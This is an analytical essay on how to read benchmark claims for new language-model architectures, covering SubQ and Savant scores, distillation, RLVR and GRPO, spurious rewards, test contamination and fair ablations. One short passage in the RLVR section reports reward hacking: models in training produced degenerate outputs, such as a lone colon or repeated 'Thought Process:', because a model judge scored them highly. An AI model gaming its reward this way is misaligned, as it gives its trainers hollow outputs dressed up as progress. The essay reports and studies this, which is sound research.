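If a parent model scores 90%, and the converted model keeps 93% of the parent's correct answers and gains 1.7 points on questions the parent missed, the converted model scores 85.4%. A model converted from a parent that scores 80% would also reach 85.4% if it kept 95% of the parent's correct answers and gained 9.4 points. Conversion and retraining made the first model worse than its parent and the second better.

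Ramirez and colleagues write that the result confirms that optimising for long texts doesn't inherently reduce reasoning quality. A single score can't support that claim without a score from before the optimisation to compare it with. They also report that in earlier versions retrieval improved while knowledge got worse, and that they added "recovery phases" of training in response. Some of the 85.4% may therefore reflect knowledge the model lost and relearned.

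SubQ trained on about a trillion tokens after its conversion, enough to learn a good deal, so its inheritance from its parent is less obvious than in Zyphra's billion-token conversions. But NVIDIA's transformer, trained from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens, scored well below 60% on MMLU, an easier exam than GPQA Diamond. Although the two models differ in size and data, SubQ is very unlikely to have learned most of its graduate-level science after the conversion. The comparison with rivals is also imprecise, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. SubQ's score of 85.4% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than its gap to Sonnet 4.6.

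LiveCodeBench's organisers keep adding new programming contest problems so that evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. Subquadratic hired Appen, a firm that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, to run this test and others. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that Appen used 1,055 problems with four attempts at each, and cites the steady supply of new problems as a protection against overfitting.

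That protection works only if the problems were published after the model was trained. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 problems, published from May 2023 to April 2025, so Appen seems to have used the whole set without a date cut-off. Every problem had been public for more than a year when SubQ 1.1 Small appeared. If the parent is a recent model, the problems probably predate its training, and they very likely predate the trillion tokens of further training too. The test therefore can't rule out that SubQ or its parent saw the solutions, though this doesn't prove that either did.

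The 89.7% is also a pass@4 score. The single-try average could be anywhere from 22.4%, if each solved problem was solved in only one of the four attempts, to 89.7%. If each attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, the average would be about 43%. Appen measured pass@1 as well, but its public summary gives only pass@4. The Next Web reported the 89.7% as the score on "a tough coding benchmark" and didn't mention the four attempts.

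RULER, a set of 13 retrieval and counting tasks, is a better test of the new layers because models use attention to look things up in a long text. SubQ 1.1 Small averaged 99.12% on texts of 128,000 tokens. The parent could already read texts of that length, so the result shows that SSA can replace the old attention on these tasks, but not that SSA made reading at that length possible.

An earlier SubQ model did less well. *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) describes Appen's tests of it in May. The model found single hidden facts every time at this length, but when the text contained many similar decoys or keys, its accuracy fell to 96%, 83% and 68% on three tasks of rising difficulty. The later model's average of 99.12% over 13 tasks means that its scores fell short of 100% by a combined 11.4 points, so no task can be below 88.6%.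 Accuracy on the hardest of the three tasks must therefore have risen by at least 20 points in about five weeks.

Training probably explains much of that rise. Its last phase included synthetic retrieval tasks, and Ramirez and colleagues used RULER to judge versions of the model during development. This is training on the test task, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the model handles unfamiliar retrieval tasks.

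The team's experience with MRCR, another long-text benchmark, supports the same point. In May, Appen reported a score of 86.2% on its hardest level, where the model has to find eight targets in up to a million tokens. The developers later found that versions with higher MRCR scores weren't reliably better at reviewing code or contracts, and some were worse. They trusted RULER more because its scores agreed more closely with their own spot checks, though these were informal and judged by team members.

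In the needle test, an evaluator hides one statement in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. SubQ scored 98% at 12 million tokens, while its attention used only 0.13% of the possible pairs of tokens. The text was about 46 times as long as the parent's window, so this is the report's strongest evidence of an ability that the unmodified parent lacked.

The evidence is narrow, though. Each length had only 50 samples, so 98% means 49 correct answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to almost 100%. According to Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, a "nano" variant took the tests at 6 and 12 million tokens, although the technical report lists the results under SubQ-1.1-Small. The task is also easy, since an ordinary search function would find a single statement keyed by a random identifier in a long text.

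**Speed.** The new layer's measured speed does not depend on the parent's knowledge. Appen timed one SSA layer on a million tokens at 381 milliseconds, compared with 21.4 seconds for FlashAttention-2, a standard fast implementation of full attention. The SSA layer is therefore 56 times as fast, but the whole model gains less because its other parts also take time. If attention took 80% of the running time (an invented figure), making it 56 times as fast would speed up the whole model by a factor of $1/(0.2 + 0.8/56)$, or 4.7.

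Appen's work makes it much less likely that Subquadratic invented or badly mismeasured its numbers, a suspicion that had led to comparisons with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. But it doesn't include the parent model's scores, the baseline needed for comparison. Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told The Next Web that the company may have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the quadratic bottleneck. For the model's knowledge and programming, the most useful next step would be for Subquadratic to name the parent and publish the parent's scores on the same tests.

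### SubQ Savant

On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic released a stronger model, Savant, with a context window of 4 million tokens, a third of the length used in the needle test. Co-founder Alex Whedon said that customers needed time to get used to such large windows, since most of those the company has worked with use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*).

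The tests in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) are harder than most of those for the earlier model:

| Test | Savant | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER at 4 million tokens | 92.6 | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
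| Fin-RATE (financial analysis) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 46.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

The RULER result is the most informative about the architecture because it covers all 13 tasks, not just finding a single needle, at a length that the parent of SubQ 1.1 Small couldn't process. Most commercial rivals stop at a million tokens, so there is no rival score to compare it with. A fair comparison would let a rival search the same text with tools, because people use such models this way on large collections today.

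On benchmarks that have also been run on other models, Savant looks like a good mid-sized model with no general advantage. It is level with GPT-6 Luna on AA-LCR and DeepSWE, and 12.6 points behind Sonnet 5.5 on Fin-RATE. These scores fit the company's description of Savant's intelligence as "approaching the Sonnet class".

Savant scored 7 points higher than SubQ 1.1 Small on GPQA. Better training could explain this, but so could a better parent, since open-weight models also improved during 2026. Subquadratic stresses that developers can train SSA natively, without first training a dense model, but this doesn't establish that Savant itself was trained from scratch.

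The time Savant takes to start answering is better evidence for the design than the single-layer tests because it reflects the whole model in service, though the company took the measurements itself. The wait rises from 10.28 seconds at 1 million tokens to 45 seconds at 4 million, or 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If quadratic attention dominated the running time, the wait would be close to 16 times as long.

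Outside tests have added little evidence so far. On SvelteBench, which tests code written for the Svelte web framework, Savant scores 100%, but so do 38 other entries, while the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.9%. A test with so many perfect scores can't rank strong models. The company's own choice of benchmarks includes GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists among its "Legacy Evaluations" and no longer counts towards its main index.

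### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A new model can also acquire an established model's abilities without using its weights. Its developers collect a large set of prompts, have a stronger model (the teacher) answer them, and train their own model (the student) on the answers. This is distillation too, but only text passes between the models. The student can therefore have any architecture and tokenizer, and the teacher can be a commercial model whose output probabilities are not public.

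The prompts used for distillation determine which tasks the student improves on, and developers tend to choose prompts that resemble the tasks on which people will judge the model. Suppose a teacher scores 90% on both a well-known test and an obscure one, and an untrained student scores 50% on both. After distillation on material that resembles the well-known test, the student might score 85% on that test and 55% on the obscure one. A results table with only the well-known test would make the student look almost as good as the teacher.

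Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and people rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own. But on tests of knowledge and programming that the training material didn't cover well, the imitations had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had picked up its confident, well-organised style, which was easy to mistake for its knowledge. More imitation data of the same broad kind barely improved the results, whereas a larger base model did improve them. Training on generated examples similar to one set of factual questions also raised scores on that set.

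Those students were small and learned mainly from short conversational answers. Later distillation has used long worked solutions, which contain more of the parent's method. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with its R1 model. One of these students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead in mathematics after equal preparation in Wang and Heckel's experiment. However, mathematics was a large part of the training data from R1, so that lead is little evidence about tasks far from the training material.

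A good score after distillation shows that a new architecture can represent what the teacher's answers convey, which someone might reasonably have doubted. It doesn't show that the architecture could have learned the same things from ordinary text, or that it would remain competitive when there is no stronger model to learn from.

A student model inherits knowledge from its teacher more easily than it inherits the ability to recall text from its prompt. A student with a fixed-size state can learn chemistry from a transformer's answers, but those answers can't enlarge its state, so it will still fail to copy a random text that exceeds its memory. If a new model matches its teacher on science questions but falls far behind on a long phonebook, the first result probably comes from the teacher and the second from the new model's own design.

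## How reinforcement learning on narrow domains raises some scores and not others

Many developers end a model's training with reinforcement learning, whether they built the model from scratch, converted a transformer or distilled a stronger model. For reasoning tasks, they usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. RLVR can add 40 points to a mathematics score in a single stage. If only one of two models has had this training, or if the training suits one of them better, readers can mistake the difference in scores for an effect of the architecture.

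### One training step

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of RLVR and the programs that check the answers. The most common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program checks them. Answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
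3. Each answer gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group of $G$ answers. If $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

4. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

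The update in the fourth step increases the quantity

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{it}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{it},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{it}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the answer. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The clip limits how far one batch of answers can push the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a correct answer started at a probability of 0.30, increasing its probability beyond 0.36 no longer raises the objective. For a token that started at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which is above 1, so the clip never stops its probability from rising.

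### Why mathematics and code dominate

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a check that is easy to run and nearly always right. In mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer and accept 86 to 93% of right ones. On general science questions they accept only 35 to 58% of right answers, presumably because there are many ways to phrase such answers. Code comes with tests that a computer can run, though the tests sometimes accept faulty programs.

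Developers usually need another language model to judge essays or medical advice, and the model in training may learn to produce bad responses that the judge scores highly. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run, 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because the judge rewarded them.

The choice of training problems affects how well a mathematics score predicts a model's other abilities. Among models trained only on general text, those better at mathematics had usually trained on more and better text, so they were better at most other things too. RLVR can raise the mathematics score without more or better text, so a capability index based on how mathematics related to other abilities in older models may overestimate the new model. Developers have responded by buying training problems for other fields. Epoch AI takes their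 heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries as a hint that skills don't carry over well between fields, but adds that developers might spend this way even if skills did carry over well.

### Gains from random rewards

RLVR can raise a score even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

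| An answer earned a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It was right | 29.1 |
| It matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random draw came up 1 (half the time) | 21.4 |
| It contained a boxed expression, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the 21.4 points gained with them must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified one such behavior. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the rewards made the model write code more often, and with random rewards it did so in 95.6% of answers. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

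The same opening sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. With random or wrong rewards, Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved very little or got worse. OLMo2 made large gains only when right answers earned the reward. Two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen often failed on these families. One of them rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, as does the method Wang and Heckel used to give models equal preparation. Their correction may therefore be less effective for models outside the Qwen family.

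Researchers disagree about why random rewards have a consistent effect. Shao and colleagues point to the clip, which holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones and so reinforces what the model already tends to do. When they removed it, scores no longer improved steadily, and instead rose or fell by chance from run to run. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) derived limits on the size of the clip's effect and concluded that the clip mostly makes the model more confident, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate.

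### Memorised problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler reason for Qwen's gains, that its training data had included the test problems. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue it. They also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer, which a model can't reliably work out from an incomplete question.

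| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer problems | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, newer problems | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The newer problems come from a May 2025 release of LiveMathBench, published after the Qwen model. This is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500.

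Wu and colleagues then needed problems that no model could have memorised. Their generator builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimals, so a model would almost never be exactly right and would almost never earn a reward of 1. They therefore gave partial credit for near misses. If the model's answer is $a$ and the true one is $b$, the reward is

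$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\Big)$$

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 loses 0.2 for absolute error and 0.002 for relative error, and scores 0.798.

On problems with five and ten steps, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best-of-16 score, even with correct rewards. So the two model families also responded differently to correct rewards on uncontaminated problems.

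The official chat format lowers the base Qwen model's score on MATH-500, so part of the gain from training that started in that format came from the model getting used to it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest that any claim that reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the original one prompted with a few worked examples, which needs no further training.

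Memorisation doesn't explain all of the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues found them in Llama and QwQ models as well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports them for Llama on only two kinds of task, which suggests that the match between model and task, which it calls "model-task alignment", matters more than the model family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated problems, which the models couldn't have memorised. In one experiment, the best of 16 runs with random rewards took an OLMo-2 model from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain over those runs was only 4.5 points, so a paper that reported only the best run would be badly misleading.

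All the models in these experiments are transformers of similar size, trained on somewhat different data. If a training method can add 20 points to one and none to another, its effect on a model with a different architecture is very hard to predict.

### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

A model that becomes more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve will score higher, and so will a model that learns to solve new ones. A single-try score can't separate these, but pass@k with a large k gives some indication. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a base model has a 10% chance on each attempt at 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest. After RLVR, it has a 70% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the others:

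| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8% | 80% |
| After RLVR | 42% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

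Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this check used only two problems. Unlike the models trained with RLVR, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts.

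The most direct reply concerns what the training rewards. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

Once a model can solve a problem at least once in 256 tries, further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, the share of problems solved within that many tries. The training still makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. In one experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised the single-try average on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while some new problems become solvable.

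Chen, Zheng and colleagues did find problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and later solved, although a larger number went the other way. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time, so some problems would cross the line in each direction by chance. A second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (The GRPO formula would give no signal there. Their reward of −1 for a wrong answer makes it possible to learn from failures alone.)

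Longer and broader training can also change which problems a model solves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the ProRL project, in which prolonged training kept extending the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while gains levelled off on others. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps. More training with 16 answers per problem left its mathematics average at about 62%, while 512 answers per problem produced further gains in mathematics, code and general reasoning puzzles. This is plausible because a larger group of answers is more likely to include a correct one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 does so 40% of the time.

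Combining skills is a good test of whether training can produce something new, and the results conflict. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored over 69% on each of two mathematical skills after RLVR but usually failed on problems that needed both. Their scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR could take a model from solving chains of two sub-problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if it had seen some two-part chains beforehand. Without them, the model made no progress, despite having the individual skills. The paper notes that an earlier study found the opposite. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the skills separately may not be enough for a model to solve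 the combined tasks.

Some of the newest work looks inside the change. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write answers to 120 competition problems, and substituted the RLVR-trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions:

| | Single-try score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
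| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens replaced | 18.44% |
| RLVR-trained model | 19.32% |

One opening word recovered about a third of the gain, and the sparse replacements recovered 90.5%. At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. RLVR had mostly added a small number of choices at important points, after which the base model could continue by itself. Similarly, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

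As of late 2026 the dispute is still open, but it has narrowed. There is strong evidence that RLVR makes models more reliable on problems they could occasionally solve, and that short training with few answers per problem adds little else. There is also decent evidence that it can bring new problems within reach when developers train for longer, sample more widely or choose problems at the edge of the model's ability. "New" is hard to define here because a language model gives every possible text some probability. An ability can only be new in the sense that nobody could have found it in a realistic number of attempts before the training. These experiments used fairly small open models and far less computing power than the largest developers have, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

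A rise from 8% to 42% on a single try is valuable to users whether the training added new ability or made existing ability more reliable, because most users can't check 256 answers. The distinction matters a great deal when comparing architectures, since a new model that has not yet had this training may have most of the same ability but show it less reliably.

### What mathematics training does to other scores

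Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer directly. They took one base model, Qwen3-14B, and trained two copies on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RLVR from the correct answers alone. The other learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) from a larger model's written solutions. A selection of the results, in percent:

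| Test | Base | RLVR | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
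| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two copies score almost the same on mathematics, so they would look equally good from the first two rows alone. Outside mathematics, the copy trained by RLVR improved on every test, while the imitating copy lost 8 points on programming and 27 on following instructions. In a wider comparison of more than 20 open models, those trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more consistently than the others.

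Gains transferred unevenly even in the good result. RLVR added 43 points on AIME 2024, 15 on graduate science, 3 on medical exams and 1 on following instructions. Transfer probably doesn't explain all of the very large gain in planning. The base model scored only 10.7% on planning and 10.0% on simple conversational questions, most likely because it had not learned to answer in the expected form, so any training that taught it to finish with a clear answer would have helped. Some of the losses in the copy trained by imitation may also come from answers in the wrong form.

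Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. For the RLVR copy, the index is 79.6 on other reasoning tests. But a small improvement on a very low starting score is a large relative gain, and the ACPBench score alone rose by 511%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15, so the scores on individual tests are a better guide.

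RLVR can also damage other abilities, particularly when the checker is unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with a noisy checker lowered a small Llama model's score on the ARC-Challenge school questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with problems that a program can check.

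### What changes with a new architecture

Every step of GRPO relies on assumptions that hold for an ordinary transformer. The formula shows where a different design would cause problems, but measuring how large each effect is in practice requires experiments.

Calculating the ratio $\rho$ requires the probability of each token in an answer. A transformer, a state space model or a hybrid can compute these probabilities exactly, in one pass per answer. A masked diffusion model can only estimate a bound on the answer's likelihood, by hiding random tokens many times. In Yue and colleagues' setup, each training step uses 128 problems with 8 answers each, so it requires likelihoods for 1,024 answers. A transformer needs 1,024 passes for this, while a diffusion model would need 131,072 at the 128 samples per answer that LLaDA's developers used for scoring.

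Developers can use fewer samples, but then the estimates are noisier. Suppose each estimated log-probability has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. Even if the model hasn't changed, the estimated ratio will be above 1.2 about a quarter of the time and below 0.8 about a fifth of the time, so the clip will cancel many updates because of random error alone. Hiding the same tokens in the old and new estimates removes much of this noise. Making only one update per batch of answers removes the need for the ratio, but requires generating new answers more often. These changes don't make the bound exact, so the training may still favour answers whose bound happens to be tight.

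A small looping model may contain no randomness, in which case its four answers to a problem are identical, all four rewards are equal, and every advantage is zero. Developers would have to add randomness before GRPO could train it. If the model reasons in lists of numbers, it also has no intermediate tokens for GRPO to make more or less likely, and varying only the final answer may be a poor substitute for trying different lines of reasoning.

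RLVR can also be applied to state space models and hybrids, but it tends to make answers longer. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. Long solutions are harder for a model with a fixed-size state, which may lose details of the problem before it finishes. But such a model generates long texts cheaply, so its developers could sample more answers per problem for the same money, which helped in *BroRL*.

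A standard training recipe can also undertrain a new architecture that is well suited to GRPO. With eight answers per problem, a model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time gets at least one success in 34% of groups. A model that solves it 1% of the time gets one in only 8%, so a modest initial disadvantage becomes much larger during training. A checker that rejects answers written in unfamiliar ways makes this worse. Models also differ in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

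Models with the same score before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can gain very different amounts from it. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of an OLMo model from different points in its pre-training, both of which scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The architecture was identical, so the difference came from what each version had learned in pre-training. A model with a new architecture that responds badly to RLVR may have had too little pre-training on relevant text, and a developer who abandons the architecture at that point could be giving up a good design.

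### Telling a narrow gain from a general one

A model's developer can separate these effects by training it once with correct rewards and again with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only about 8 points depended on correct rewards. The two parts may not add up exactly, since the model relied less on code as training with correct rewards went on. The same comparison on a new architecture would show how much of its gain came from behavior it already had. The comparison should include several runs of each kind, because results with random rewards vary so much, and should use problems written after the model's training data ends. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5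 points.

A model that also scores higher on new mathematics problems has really improved, but the improvement may be confined to mathematics. Readers can check this with a table like Huan and colleagues', which gives scores from before and after training for tasks that the training left out. The table should include some tasks whose answers no program can easily check, since developers are less likely to have trained on those. If scores rise by 43 points in competition mathematics and by 1 in instruction following, averaging the two would hide that the model has become much better at mathematics and hardly better at following instructions.

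Outsiders usually see only the finished model, but they can check whether the gap between its results in mathematics and code and its results elsewhere is wider than in established models with similar overall scores. A wider gap would be a good reason not to infer the model's general capability from its mathematics score, though it wouldn't prove that RLVR caused the gap, because the pre-training data could have the same effect. If the developer publishes scores from before reinforcement learning, readers can also compare two architectures at that stage and see whether the new model's lead existed before the training or came from it.

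## Experiments that separate the architecture from everything else

Comparing two models before reinforcement learning removes one difference between them, but their data, size and earlier training may still differ. To measure what an architecture contributes, researchers train a control model that differs only in architecture, using the same data, training procedure, tuning effort and computing budget. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a finished system and check how much the score changes.

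### Equal tuning and suitable training

Differences in tuning effort are easy to overlook. A team may try many learning rates and other settings for its own design but only a few for the control. Suppose the scores of individual training runs are normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 2 runs would then average 60.8, and the best of 50 would average 63.4. A team that made 50 runs of its new design and 2 of the control would, on average, report a gain of about 2.5 points even if the designs were equally good.

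Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed in 2017 that unequal tuning can change a ranking. Researchers had reported better perplexity for several new recurrent networks than for the LSTM, a design from 1997. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis and his colleagues gave old and new designs the same large automated search for good settings. The LSTM then beat the newer networks on two standard collections of text, so at least part of the reported progress had come from unequal tuning.

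Using one training procedure for both models can also be unfair if it suits only one of them. The Long Range Arena, a set of tests from 2020, has sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Researchers usually trained each model on these tasks from random starting values, and the state space model S4 beat the transformer by roughly 30 points on average. In *Never Train from Scratch* (2023), Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta first trained each model to fill in missing parts of the task's own inputs, which required no extra data. Both models improved, but the transformer improved so much more that it matched S4. Most of the original gap therefore came from how badly transformers learn from labels alone.

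### Matching parameters, operations or time

"The same computing budget" has several meanings, and the choice can decide which design wins. Suppose a looping model has 10 million parameters and applies all of them 8 times to each token, so it needs about 80 million multiplications per token. Its software uses the processor half as efficiently as a transformer's, so it takes as long as a transformer with 160 million parameters. If the looping model scores 40, the comparison could look like this (the scores are invented):

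| What is equal | Size of the transformer | Transformer's score | Looping model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 million | 30 | +10 |
| Operations | 80 million | 38 | +2 |
| Running time | 160 million | 45 | −5 |

Matching models by parameter count makes sense when memory is the limit, as it may be on a phone. Matching them by running time helps a buyer choose a model to use today. Matching them by number of operations is usually best for judging a design's long-term promise, because software can improve. But a looping model has to finish each loop before it starts the next, and better software can't remove that delay entirely.

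Real experiments run into the same difficulty. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an extra level of looping to three small models while keeping the number of parameters the same. In one model, the new version applied its lower network 24 times per pass and the original only 4 times, so any gain could have come from the extra computation. In another, both versions applied the network 21 times, but the new one received the puzzle's input less often. Because the experiments used a single graphics processor, none of the versions trained long enough to solve more than a few puzzles, and their scores were too close to zero to rank the designs.

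### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One of those three models had already undergone much more informative ablations. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore research laboratory Sapient, introduced it. They reported that the model, with 27 million parameters and trained on only about 1,000 tasks, scored about 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grid puzzles. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, had scored 15.8%. Wang and colleagues attributed their result to a design inspired by the brain, and posts about the model drew more than 4 million views.

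The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contains two small transformer networks. A fast one updates a state $z_L$ and a slow one updates a state $z_H$, where $x$ is the input grid:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$$

In one pass, the fast network runs twice and the slow one once, and then the same sequence repeats. An outer loop runs up to 16 of these passes. After each pass, the model produces a complete answer and a score that determines whether to stop. If it continues, the next pass starts from the states the previous one ended with. Training corrects the model after every pass, not just the last.

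The paper included a control, an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0%. But HRM had both the two-speed design and the adaptive outer loop, and the control had neither, so the comparison couldn't show which of them had roughly doubled the score.

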